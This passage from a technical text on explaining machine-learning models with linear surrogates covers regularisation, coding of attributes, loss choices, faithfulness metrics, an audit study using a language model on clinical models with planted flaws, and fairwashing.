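The lasso adds an L1 penalty to the squared error, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute factors:

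Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

This penalty sets some factors to exactly zero, which removes those attributes, and shrinks the remaining factors. In the earlier example of four houses, the model added $80k per thousand square feet. With prices in thousands of dollars, λ = 200 lowers this factor to $60k, and λ = 800 or more makes it zero. The $60k misdescribes the model, so the lasso should only pick the attributes, and an ordinary least-squares fit should then supply their factors. The penalty's effect also depends on the units. With living area in square feet, the factor is 0.08 instead of 80, and λ = 200 leaves it practically unchanged, so statisticians usually divide each attribute by its standard deviation before using the lasso.

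Exact methods for choosing the best subset of attributes have become much faster. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a 2016 solver that found provably best subsets among hundreds to a few thousand attributes, with clear gains in accuracy and interpretability over the lasso. A 2026 solver that uses graphics processors handles up to 100,000 attributes. An explanation with only a few attributes therefore rarely needs an approximate method.

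Any method should select attributes by how well they reproduce the model's outputs, not the labels. Otherwise, race and sex could end up in an explanation of the Chicago police score. The model may still use an attribute that is missing from the table, because a related attribute in the table can carry part of its effect.

The attributes don't have to be the model's own inputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a neural network on data from pneumonia patients, whose measurements doctors had sorted into bands such as normal or high. They then explained the network with an additive model that used the original measurements. Its curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate had steps at the edges of the bands. A single factor for each measurement would have reduced each curve to an average slope.

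### Categories, units and the average case

A categorical attribute such as the type of heating has to be converted to numbers. Coding gas as 1, oil as 2 and electricity as 3 would force a change from gas to oil to have the same effect on the estimate as a change from oil to electricity. The standard solution is a yes/no column, coded 1 and 0, for every category except one. The omitted category is the reference, and each factor is the difference from it. If gas is the reference, a factor of −$8k for oil means that the estimate is $8k lower for a house with oil heating than for the same house with gas. If gas also had a column, the heating columns would add up to the intercept's column of ones, and the factors would no longer have a unique solution. Choosing a different reference changes every factor in the group but doesn't change the estimates.

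Whether to treat an ordered scale as a single number or give each level its own column is a matter of judgement. Bo and colleagues treat building grade as a number, so in their explanation for smaller houses each step up the scale adds the same $120k. Separate columns would show whether the forest's predicted price changes by the same amount at every step, but they would make the table longer.

The size of a factor depends on its attribute's units. In the same explanation, a bathroom adds about $16k and a year of age about $2.4k. But if the standard deviations are 0.75 bathrooms and 30 years, a typical difference in bathrooms changes the estimate by $12k and a typical difference in age changes it by $72k. Multiplying each factor by its attribute's standard deviation allows a fairer comparison. This works badly for rare yes/no attributes. If one house in a hundred has a pool, the standard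 deviation is 0.1, and a pool worth $50k would appear as $5k.

An intercept like the adjustment of −$697k in the first example can confuse lay users, as Wang, Zhang and Lim note in *Transferable XAI* (2026). They remove it by centring, which means subtracting the average from each attribute. The estimate for the average case is

ỹ_avg = w₁x̄₁ + … + wₚx̄ₚ + w₀

where x̄₁ is the average of the first attribute and so on. Subtracting this from the formula for a single case cancels w₀ and leaves

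ỹ = ỹ_avg + w₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + wₚ(xₚ − x̄ₚ)

The factors and the estimates stay the same. With least squares, ỹ_avg is also the average of the model's outputs over the cases in the fit. For the three houses in the first section, the explanation was $120k plus $160k per thousand square feet. The average house has 2,000 square feet and an output of $440k, so the centred version starts at $440k and adds or subtracts $160k for every thousand square feet above or below 2,000. Both versions give $600k for a house of 3,000 square feet. The average of a yes/no attribute may not match any real case, such as 0.01 of a pool, so it is often clearer to leave "no" as the starting point for these attributes.

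### Probability, log-odds or decision

Many models return a probability, and whether a linear explanation works can depend on the scale used to express that probability. For example, a model might have two yes/no attributes and log-odds that start at 0 and rise by 2 for each attribute present. If the four combinations are equally common, least squares gives the following.

| First attribute | Second attribute | Log-odds | Probability | Linear fit to the probability |
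|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

In log-odds, the fit is exact, with an intercept of 0 and two factors of 2. In probability, an attribute adds 0.38 if the other is absent but only 0.10 if it is present, because there is little room left below 1. Each attribute's factor is the average, 0.24, which doesn't match its effect in any of the four cases. The fit also gives an impossible probability of 1.05.

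Fitting the factors to hard decisions loses even more information. If the output is 1 whenever the model's probability exceeds 0.6, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and each factor is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each factor is again 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, every output is 1 and both factors are zero, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

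Researchers who train simple models to imitate neural networks therefore tend to use logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. With two classes, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) argues that very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so the simple model learns nothing from the differences between them, while logits preserve those differences. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) also tries logits as the target and converts the simple model's estimates back to probabilities. Tan, Caruana and colleagues fit their explanations to logits for classification, and to the model's output itself when it predicts a quantity such as the number of rented bicycles.

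Log-odds also have drawbacks. A factor of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which few people can translate into a change in risk. The scale also exaggerates differences between extreme probabilities. The gap between 0.001 and 0.0001 is 2.3 in log-odds, more than the gap between 0.50 and 0.88, so fitting on this scale can reduce accuracy on doubtful cases in order to match differences too small to matter. Finally, a random forest can return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite, so these values have to be replaced before fitting. Replacing 1 with 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.6, while 0.999 gives 6.9. If many cases are affected, this arbitrary choice changes the factors.

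Bo and colleagues preferred to study predictions of quantities because the effects of attributes shrink at high and low probabilities. For heart disease, though, they treated the forest's probability as a risk score and fitted a straight sum to it. Those factors are easy to read as percentage points but, like the 0.24 in the table, they average over large and small effects. This is reasonable if most probabilities lie between about 0.2 and 0.8, where probability and log-odds are nearly proportional. If many lie near 0 or 1, a sum fitted to log-odds will usually be more faithful, and a few worked cases can show readers what its factors mean in probability.

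### Squared, absolute and logistic loss

An explanation with four attributes gives the same estimate to all houses that share those four values, even if the model prices them differently because of their location. If the model prices three such houses at $300k, $320k and $1,000k, the single estimate with the smallest squared error is their mean, $540k, and the one with the smallest absolute error is their median, $320k. Minimizing squared error therefore fits a linear explanation toward the mean output for given attributes, and minimizing absolute error fits it toward the median.

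Squared error gives great weight to extreme outputs. Sale prices in King County ran from $72k to $7.7 million, with a median of $452k, so a few mansions can be very far from any line. A house that the explanation misses by $2 million counts as much as 400 houses missed by $100k under squared error, but only as much as 20 under absolute error. Absolute loss is preferable if the explanation is for people with ordinary houses. Squared loss is preferable if large misses are especially harmful or if the estimates have to add up to the right total, as an insurer's premiums do. Explaining the logarithm of the price also reduces the mansions' influence, and it turns each factor into a percentage change in price.

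For probabilities there is also logistic loss. The weighted sum s then stands for log-odds, the estimated probability is q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the fit minimises

−Σᵢ [pᵢ × log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × log(1 − qᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the model's probability for case i. In the example with two attributes, this gives the same exact factors of 2 as least squares on the log-odds. It never produces an estimate above 1, it accepts outputs of exactly 0 or 1, and it gives little weight to differences among extreme probabilities. A small error in the log-odds counts about 14 times as much at a probability of 0.50 as at 0.98. These properties make it the better choice for a forest that often returns 0 or 1. It also works with hard decisions, with one exception: if some weighted sum separates every yes from every no, the loss keeps falling as the factors grow, and the fit has no finite solution without a penalty on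 their size.

### How many queries

If the model is exactly linear in p attributes on the chosen scale, p + 1 queries are enough to find the factors. The first query runs a starting case, and the rest change one attribute at a time, so that each change in the output determines one factor. One more query at a different point tests whether the model is linear, though passing this test is only weak evidence that it is.

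For any other model, the factors depend on which cases one queries. In the example with three houses, the line through the first two rises by $100k per thousand square feet, the line through the last two by $220k, and the line fitted to all three by $160k. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) fits lines to two sets of five inputs with noiseless responses, and shows that the lines differ when the response is curved but coincide when it is straight. According to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

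Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, work out how many queries one needs to approximate the line fitted to all cases. Let d be the number of coefficients, including the intercept, and let M be the sum of the full fit's squared errors. A number of queries proportional to d/ε is enough to keep the sum of squared differences between the new line's estimates and the full fit's to at most ε × M on average. They prove that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. With four attributes and an intercept, ε = 0.01 requires on the order of 500 queries. If the full fit typically misses the model's prices by $70k, the estimates from those queries would typically be within $7k of the full fit's.

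This result requires a careful choice of cases. If only one house in the list has a lift, the factor for lifts depends entirely on that house, and a random sample will probably miss it. A common remedy is to sample each case in proportion to its leverage, which measures how strongly a case's output affects its own estimate. The fit then gives more weight to sampled cases that had a low chance of selection. Leverage sampling needs on the order of d log d + d/ε queries, and Chen and Price's method reduces this to the order of d/ε.

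This matters when each output costs money or takes hours to compute, but it is unnecessary for a random forest that can price 21,613 houses in seconds. Either way, one can refit the factors on random resamples of the queried cases, and the spread of the results shows how much each factor depends on which cases were used.

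## Reading the factors when the model is not linear

In the King County explanation, each bathroom adds $17k to the estimate. The $17k is a kind of average, because the random forest is not a weighted sum of the four attributes. It depends on the houses in the fit and on the other attributes in the table. If the forest were a weighted sum, the regression would give the same $17k whichever houses were used.

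### The closest line depends on the inputs

Least squares splits the model's output f(x) into a linear part and a remainder, η(x):

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + η(x)

Over the cases in the fit, η averages zero and is uncorrelated with every attribute, like the errors of any least-squares fit with an intercept. The linear part is a projection of f, meaning that it is the linear function with the smallest average squared difference from f over the chosen inputs. A different set of inputs can give a different linear function.

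Take a model that squares its only input. Fitting a line to its outputs over three ranges of evenly spread inputs gives the following.

| Inputs | Factor | Intercept | R² against the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | −2.17 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. A line fitted between 0 and 1 gives an estimate of 1.33 at an input of 1.5, while the model returns 2.25. When the line is fitted between −1 and 1, the factor is zero, even though the output depends only on this input.

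*Models as Approximations I* states the general rule that the factors depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is non-linear. This is partly why explanations fitted to a narrow range of cases tend to look good, since most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short stretch. A table of factors should therefore come with a description of the inputs used to fit them. If there are several attributes, the description should include the average and range of each and how they vary together, because the factors depend on all of these.

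### What a factor averages

For a single attribute, the factor is the average of the slopes between all pairs of cases, weighted by the squared distance between the cases in each pair. For the three invented houses in the first section, the slopes between neighbours are $100k and $220k per thousand square feet, and the slope between the smallest and the largest is $160k. The last pair is twice as far apart, so it counts four times as much, and the factor is (100 + 220 + 4 × 160)/6 = $160k. With several attributes, the same holds for each attribute after adjusting it by subtracting the value that a regression on the other attributes predicts for it.

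A factor can also be read as a weighted average of the slopes of the model's curve at each point. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives the weights, which come from a 1996 theorem by Yitzhaki. They are largest at the attribute's mean and fall to zero at the ends of its range. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight at a point t is 6t(1 − t). If a model's output is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1, the factor is 1.5 when the jump is at 0.5 and 0.54 when it is at 0.9. The position of jumps therefore matters when reading factors for random forests, whose outputs change only in jumps.

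If the attributes follow a normal distribution, the weights become simple. For one attribute with mean μ and variance σ², the normal density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −(x − μ)φ(x)/σ². Integration by parts then gives, for a smooth model,

average of f′ = ∫f′φ dx = −∫fφ′ dx = ∫f·(x − μ)φ dx / σ² = Cov(x, f)/σ²

The last expression is the least-squares factor, so the factor equals the plain average of the model's slope over the inputs, a result known as Stein's lemma. For the squaring model, the slope at x is 2x, so normal inputs with a mean of 3 give a factor of 6, whatever their spread.

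With several attributes, the gradient replaces the slope, listing how fast the output changes as each attribute moves while the others stay fixed. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the least-squares factors equal the average gradient for normally distributed inputs, even when the attributes are correlated. They studied local explanations, with inputs scattered around a single case, but the algebra is the same for a whole population. *GLIME* (2023) adds that the factors approach the gradient at the case itself as the scatter shrinks. For normal inputs, global and local explanations of this kind therefore differ only in where, and how widely, they average the gradient.

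A related result, due to the statistician David Brillinger, applies to models that compute a weighted sum and then apply a nonlinear function to it, as a logistic regression does when it turns log-odds into a probability. *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) states that, for normal inputs, the least-squares factors are proportional to the weights inside the model. For example, suppose a model's log-odds are 2x₁ + x₂, where the two attributes are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. A linear fit to the model's probabilities gives factors of about 0.28 and 0.14, which are smaller than the weights but in the same 2:1 ratio.

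Real attributes are rarely normally distributed. Kunievsky shows that a factor is still a weighted average of the model's slopes for its attribute if the average value of that attribute is a linear function of the other attributes in the table. This condition holds when the attributes are independent or when the only other attribute is a yes/no column. Groups in which the attribute varies more get more weight. Suppose a model adds $10k per bathroom for flats and $30k for houses, the data contain equal numbers of each, and the number of bathrooms has a variance of 0.25 among flats and 0.75 among houses. With a flat/house column in the table, the factor for bathrooms is $25k rather than the simple average of $20k.

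When the condition fails, each factor is a weighted average shrunk towards zero plus a bias, and the bias can be the whole factor. Suppose a model returns x₁² and never uses x₂. Let x₁ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₂ equal x₁² plus independent noise with variance 2. A regression on both attributes gives x₁ a factor of 0 and x₂ a factor of 0.5, because x₂ is correlated with x₁², which a linear term in x₁ can't capture.

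Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, the reoffending score. ProPublica's regression suggested that African Americans receive higher scores after controlling for criminal history and sex. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* objects that this regression assumed a linear effect of age. It estimates that the raw score falls by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 per year from there to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. A straight line can't fully capture this curve, and the regression can attribute the remaining effect of age to any attribute correlated with it. After subtracting the estimated curve, the paper finds that the score does not necessarily depend on race. Because the estimate rests on assumptions about a secret formula, the paper casts doubt on ProPublica's conclusion but does not establish that the score is independent of race.

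### Correlated and missing attributes

COMPAS draws on 137 variables, most of which are absent from ProPublica's data. Missing attributes can distort factors even when the model is perfectly linear. Suppose a model computes 2x₁, and x₂ is an attribute that it never uses. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A regression on both gives the correct factors, 2 and 0. If x₁ is missing from the table, x₂ gets

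0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

that is, its own factor plus the factor of the missing attribute times the slope of x₁ on x₂. An attribute that the model never uses now appears to drive it. The R² of 0.25 warns that something is missing, but not what.

The factor of 1 correctly describes the outputs, because cases with a higher x₂ receive higher outputs, by 1 per unit on average. Which regression to run therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model gives lower scores to one ethnic group should leave out the other attributes, since the group is affected whether or not the model uses ethnicity directly. To find out whether the model uses ethnicity, the auditor needs to include every attribute the model uses.

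Tan and colleagues deliberately included race and sex in their surrogates. They argue that removing such an attribute from a model makes bias harder to detect, because the bias then enters through correlated attributes in a complicated way. Leaving the attribute out of an explanation causes the same problem. The near-zero weights for race and sex in their Chicago audit are informative for two reasons. The table also contained every attribute that the police score uses, and the surrogate's curves left no unexplained curvature for another attribute to pick up, as x₂ picked up the curvature in the example with x₁².

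Near-duplicate attributes cause a different problem. Let the model still compute 2x₁, but let the correlation between x₁ and x₂ be 0.99. These four explanations are almost equally faithful:

| Factor for x₁ | Factor for x₂ | R² against the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.98 |

A reader would draw quite different conclusions from these sets of factors, and one set has a negative factor for an attribute that has no effect. Because this model is exactly linear, least squares still finds 2 and 0. When a model is only roughly linear, small departures from linearity determine how the total is divided between the factors, and the division can change with a new sample of cases. A factor's variance increases tenfold at a correlation of 0.95 and about fiftyfold at 0.99.

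The two factors in the table add up to 2 in every row, so the effect of raising both attributes together is well determined. That is usually the only effect that matters in practice, since near-duplicate attributes seldom change separately. An explanation can keep one of the two attributes, with a note that its factor covers both.

### How uncertain a factor is

Statistics packages print a standard error beside every factor. The textbook formula treats the residuals, the gaps between the line and the data, as random noise with the same spread everywhere. A deterministic model's outputs contain no such noise, so the residuals show where the line fails to match the model, and they follow a pattern. The factor is uncertain only because a different sample of inputs would have produced a different line. If the fit includes every case the explanation is meant to describe, the factor has no sampling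 uncertainty.

For the squaring model with 100 normal inputs of mean 3 and variance 1, the factor is about 6 and R² is about 0.95. The textbook standard error is about 0.14, but the factor's standard deviation over repeated samples is about 0.32, more than twice as large. This is because the line fits worst at the extreme inputs, which also influence its slope the most.

The econometrician Halbert White published a formula in 1980 that allows for this. Write rᵢ for the residual of case i and zᵢ for its adjusted attribute value, as defined above. The two squared standard errors are then

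textbook: (Σrᵢ²/n) / Σzᵢ²

White: Σrᵢ²zᵢ² / (Σzᵢ²)²

White's version, called the sandwich estimator, counts a residual more heavily when the case lies far from the average. The two versions agree when the size of the residuals is unrelated to z². White's version remains valid if the outputs also contain real noise.

*Models as Approximations I* proves that the textbook standard error can be too small or too large by any amount. It is too small when the misfit is concentrated at the extremes of an attribute's range and too large when the misfit is concentrated near the middle. In the paper's example, a regression of homelessness on features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, White's standard error was 1.8 times the textbook one for the share of industrial property but only 0.58 times for median income. The homelessness data are real outcomes with noise of their own, but the example shows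 how much the two formulas can disagree within one regression.

The bootstrap, the refitting on random resamples described in the previous section, estimates the same standard error without a formula. Each resample is as large as the original sample and is drawn with replacement, keeping each case together with its output. Another version keeps the inputs fixed and shuffles the residuals among them. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) advises against this version because it again treats misfit as noise. White's formula and the bootstrap of whole cases usually agree closely, but both need a fairly large sample, and a few extreme cases can make White's formula inaccurate.

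The standard error can be small even when the model's slope varies widely. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error for the squaring model falls to about 0.03, while the slope still ranges from 2 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 5.

### Testing a factor by changing one attribute

A careful reading of the bathroom factor is that, among these houses and after linear adjustment for living area, grade and age, the forest's price is on average $17k higher per additional bathroom. Leaving out the other attributes, or the restriction to these houses, changes the claim. The factor also doesn't imply that an extra bathroom would raise the forest's price for a particular house by $17k. For the 66-year-old house in the first section, the local factor was slightly negative.

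Anyone who can query the model can test that stronger claim directly:

1. Draw some cases at random and record the model's output for each.
2. Change one attribute by a realistic amount, such as one bathroom, and leave all the model's other inputs as they are, including those missing from the table.
3. Query the model again and divide the change in output by the change in the attribute.
4. Compare these ratios with the factor, looking at their spread as well as their average.

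For the squaring model between 0 and 1, a step from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.5, and a step from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 1.7. The factor of 1 is a fair average but is far from both ratios. Between −1 and 1 the ratios average about zero, like the factor, but their spread shows that the input affects the output. In the example where x₂ stood in for a missing x₁, every ratio is zero while the factor is 1, which shows that the model doesn't use x₂. If all the ratios are close to the factor, it is fair to say that changing the attribute changes the model's output by about that much per unit, at least for cases like these.

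The step has to be large enough to change the output of a random forest, which often stays the same after a tiny change in an input. It also has to be small enough to keep the case realistic, which is difficult when two inputs nearly duplicate each other. For example, a house with 200 extra square feet of living area but the same total floor area may not be possible.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, tested a whole set of factors at once. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Treating the images as draws from a mixture of normal distributions, they used Stein's lemma to compute the network's closest linear function from its weights, without any queries. This gave one factor per pixel for each of the ten digits, which they reduced to ten patterns of pixels. Removing four of these patterns from the test images brought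 the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten left it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits.

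## Checking how faithful the explanation is

Changing one attribute at a time tests only a single factor. To test the whole sum, researchers compare the estimates ỹ with the model's outputs ŷ on the inputs set aside before the fit. They commonly summarise this comparison in one of three ways, but an explanation can do well on all three and still misdescribe how the model treats a particular group of people.

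### R², average error and matching decisions

R² against the model's outputs is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ỹᵢ)² / Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − m)²

where m is the average output over these inputs. It is 1 if the sum reproduces every output exactly and 0 if the sum does no better than giving m for every case. On new inputs it can be negative. Because of the denominator, R² depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose an explanation misses a model's prices by $70k (root mean square). If the prices have a standard deviation of $300k, R² is 1 − (70/300)² = 0.95. Within one district, where the standard deviation might be $100k, errors of the same size give an R² of 0.51.

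The mean absolute error, (1/n) × Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − ỹᵢ|, is in the output's own units, so users can judge whether it matters. An error of $68k, the mean in the King County data, is tolerable for a million-dollar house but not for one priced at $150k. The measure ignores the sign of the errors, so it can be the same whether they scatter around zero or all disadvantage the same people.

When a model's output is used to make a yes-or-no decision, many papers report the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same decision as the model. This share can be high even for a useless explanation. If a bank's model rejects 5% of applicants, an explanation that approves everyone reproduces 95% of the decisions but none of the rejections, so it is better to report agreement separately for approvals and rejections. The share also ignores how close the explanation's estimate is to the model's output. With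 a threshold of 0.5, an estimate of 0.51 counts as matching an output of 0.99, but an estimate of 0.49 doesn't count as matching an output of 0.51.

Any measure of faithfulness should score the sum that readers see. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that research on image models often fails to do this. The explanations they studied list concepts, such as a car's tyre or headlight, with a weight for each. Earlier papers had scored such explanations by passing the concepts through a more complicated function, in one case a small neural network, that ignored the weights and was never shown to readers. Kumar and Ahuja used a plain weighted sum instead. They also proposed checking that measured faithfulness falls as random concepts replace the real ones, and only their own measure passed. The equivalent mistake with house prices would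 be to publish four factors but report the R² of a surrogate with forty.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measures for evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which ones to use. A universal threshold for R² would make little sense, since the same errors can give an R² of 0.95 or 0.51 depending on how much the model's outputs vary.

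Sensitivity analysis studies which input attributes cause most of the variation in a simulation's output. Its practitioners often multiply each factor by its attribute's standard deviation and divide by the output's standard deviation. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the squares of these standardised factors add up to R². With an R² of 0.6, a ranking of attributes by these factors accounts for 60% of the output's variance and leaves 40% unexplained, so analysts report R² next to the ranking. Palar and colleagues describe how engineers first use such global analyses to find broad trends, then use local methods to examine critical regions, such as failure modes.

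In their study of stroke models, Liu and Yang set two conditions before running any audits. The language model's surrogates had to reach a mean R² of at least 0.95, and that mean could be no more than 0.02 below the mean for surrogates fitted by an analyst. The second condition is more informative because it compares the language model's surrogates with what ordinary methods achieve on the same models and patients.

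It is also useful to compare the explanation with a deliberately poor one. Dawes's results with random weights suggest keeping the sign of each factor's weight, drawing its size at random, rescaling the sum to fit the outputs, and computing R² again. If R² hardly falls, the original R² is evidence for the total but not for any single factor.

### How an average hides a fault

All these measures average over cases, so a serious fault in a small group barely affects them. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death, and its log-odds are a weighted sum of the patient's attributes. This sum has a variance of 1.5. For 10% of patients, who don't differ from the rest in these attributes, the model also subtracts 1 from the log-odds. This divides the odds by 2.7, so if a patient's attributes imply a risk of 30%, the model predicts 14%.

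The subtracted amount is −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09. Because it is independent of the weighted sum, the two variances add up to 1.59. A least-squares fit to the attributes gets every factor right. It can't represent the subtraction except by its average of −0.1, which goes into the intercept, and the leftover error has a variance of 0.09. Therefore

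R² = 1 − 0.09/1.59 = 0.94

In general, if the linear part has variance V and a share p of cases, independent of it, is shifted by δ, then R² = V/(V + p(1 − p)δ²). A shift of −3 for one patient in a hundred, which divides that patient's odds by 20, also gives an R² of 0.94.

Scoring the groups separately shows the fault. The last column is calculated assuming that the linear part is normally distributed around zero and that the model raises an alarm when the log-odds are positive.

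| Cases | Average of output minus estimate | Mean absolute error | R² | Decisions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 94% |
| The shifted tenth | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 74% |
| Everyone else | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 97% |

The most direct check is therefore to average the residuals, output minus estimate, within each group that matters. This average understates the shift if group membership is related to the attributes, because the fitted factors then account for part of the shift. For example, if the model subtracts 1 for everyone over 80, the factor for age falls, and the average residual of people over 80 is smaller than 1 in size. Adding a yes/no column for the group and refitting avoids this problem. The factor for that column equals the shift, which is −1 in both examples.

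Residuals can also be large in the tails, the lowest and highest values of an attribute or of the output. The model from the previous section squares an input with mean 3 and variance 1. The best line for it is 6x − 8, with an R² of 0.95. This line is 1 too high at x = 3, but 3 too low at x = 5 and 8 too low at x = 6. If only the highest scores lead to action, as in fraud detection, the errors at that end matter most.

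The third check is to score the explanation on a different population. Suppose another hospital uses the same model, but half of its patients belong to the shifted group. The average squared error of the old explanation is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, the variance of the outputs is 1.75, and R² falls to 0.77. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate also became much less faithful for the lowest incomes.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

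Liu and Yang's study included faults very similar to the one in this example. Eight of their 24 flawed models subtract 1 from the log-odds of a subgroup that makes up 6% to 13% of the training patients. In one model, the subgroup was women who had lost half of their field of vision. The models used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined the trial. Liu and Yang scored the surrogates on the inputs of 7,686 patients who joined later than the training patients.

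The analyst's surrogates were least-squares fits to the log-odds. Their 42 terms allowed curved effects for the continuous inputs and included two products of inputs. Across the 32 models, flawed and clean, these surrogates had a mean R² of 0.959 and a mean absolute error of 0.186 in log-odds. The language model's much longer surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 and a mean absolute error of 0.126. These results don't measure how faithful a plain table of factors would have been.

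The planted flaws had little effect on R² for the logistic regressions. The analyst's surrogates had nearly the same form as the clean logistic regressions, with no terms for the planted subgroups, yet R² was at least 0.968 for all eight models. An auditor who only checked whether R² exceeded 0.95 would have passed all eight, including the six with a flaw.

In each audit, the language model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a surrogate and a separate list of problems, both by running code that queried the audited model. Liu and Yang counted the flaw as found in 69 of 72 runs, judging only the list. Those runs are therefore evidence about what direct queries can reveal. The study did not test whether someone who read only the surrogate would have noticed the flaws.

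The script that found all 24 flaws also used queries, but with a linear fit as a baseline. To look for subgroups, it fitted the log-odds with one linear term per input, added a yes/no column for a candidate group, and reported the group if the column's factor was at least 0.5 in size. Candidate groups met one to three conditions, such as being over a certain age and having a particular deficit. Liu and Yang first measured a group's departure by its average residual, which understated the planted shifts. They changed both the measure and the search after the script failed to find any planted subgroup in a test on simulated outcomes.

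The comparison favours the script, which was written to look for the three known kinds of flaw and had a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find an unexpected kind of flaw. The language model's three misses were all on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had planted a flaw by reversing the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest effect they reversed.

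After seeing the results, Liu and Yang also sorted the 655 reports from the language model that had failed their check of the model's average behaviour. In 412 cases the model behaved as reported, but the effect was smaller than the check's minimum of 0.25 in log-odds. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of the patients, though not on average, and they could not find the behaviour described in the remaining 164. Most of the reports were about sudden steps in risk, and tree-based models produce their predictions entirely in steps.

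The order of the list helped only on flawed models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On clean models, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed was not in the model.

### Choosing attributes for a particular suspicion

An explanation that is less faithful overall may be more useful to a regulator who suspects discrimination. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who can understand only a linear regression of a lender's scores on a few attributes. The regulator prescribes the factors of this regression, and the lender may use any model, however complex, whose scores give those factors.

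If the lender wants the most accurate model allowed, it replaces the linear part of its preferred model with the prescribed one and keeps the rest, so anything the regression leaves out stays as the lender wants it. Blattner and colleagues conclude that the regression should contain the attributes on which the two sides disagree, rather than those that explain the most variance.

Their hiring example shows the difference. An employer scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. Suppose half have a degree, 30% have gaps, and the two attributes are independent and have equally large effects on the score. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.21, so the degree alone gives an R² of 0.54 and gaps alone 0.46. An explanation limited to one attribute would include the degree. But if gaps are more common among women, that explanation leaves out the attribute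 that puts them at a disadvantage.

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and 518 variables, and it approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. The regulator wanted smaller differences between ethnic minorities and the majority, and could constrain five factors. These belonged to the attributes that best predict repayment in one version of the test, and to those that best predict minority status in the other. The gaps below are majority minus minority, in percentage points.

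| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Constrained on the best predictors of repayment | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Constrained on the best predictors of minority status | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Only a linear model with five attributes allowed | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap in approvals, with little extra loss of accuracy. Its advantage in average predicted repayment was much smaller, 4.0 points against 4.6, so the approval result may depend heavily on the 85% threshold. The advantage was also small in a second test, where the regulator cared about errors in a severe downturn. The mean squared error was 0.1778 without a constraint, 0.1564 with the general explanation and 0.1555 with the targeted one. The evidence for constraining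 the factors at all is therefore stronger than the evidence for targeting them.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows which factors to prescribe. To know this, the regulator needs its own model and data on the same population.

### Explanations chosen to look fair

A company that chooses its model's explanation can pick one that hides the harm. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules, penalising each list for disagreeing with the model, treating two groups differently and being long.

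One of the models was a random forest that predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The share predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with a gap of 5.8 points that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of decisions. On ProPublica's data about reoffending, the gap fell from 17 to 8 points, but agreement was only 74.8%.

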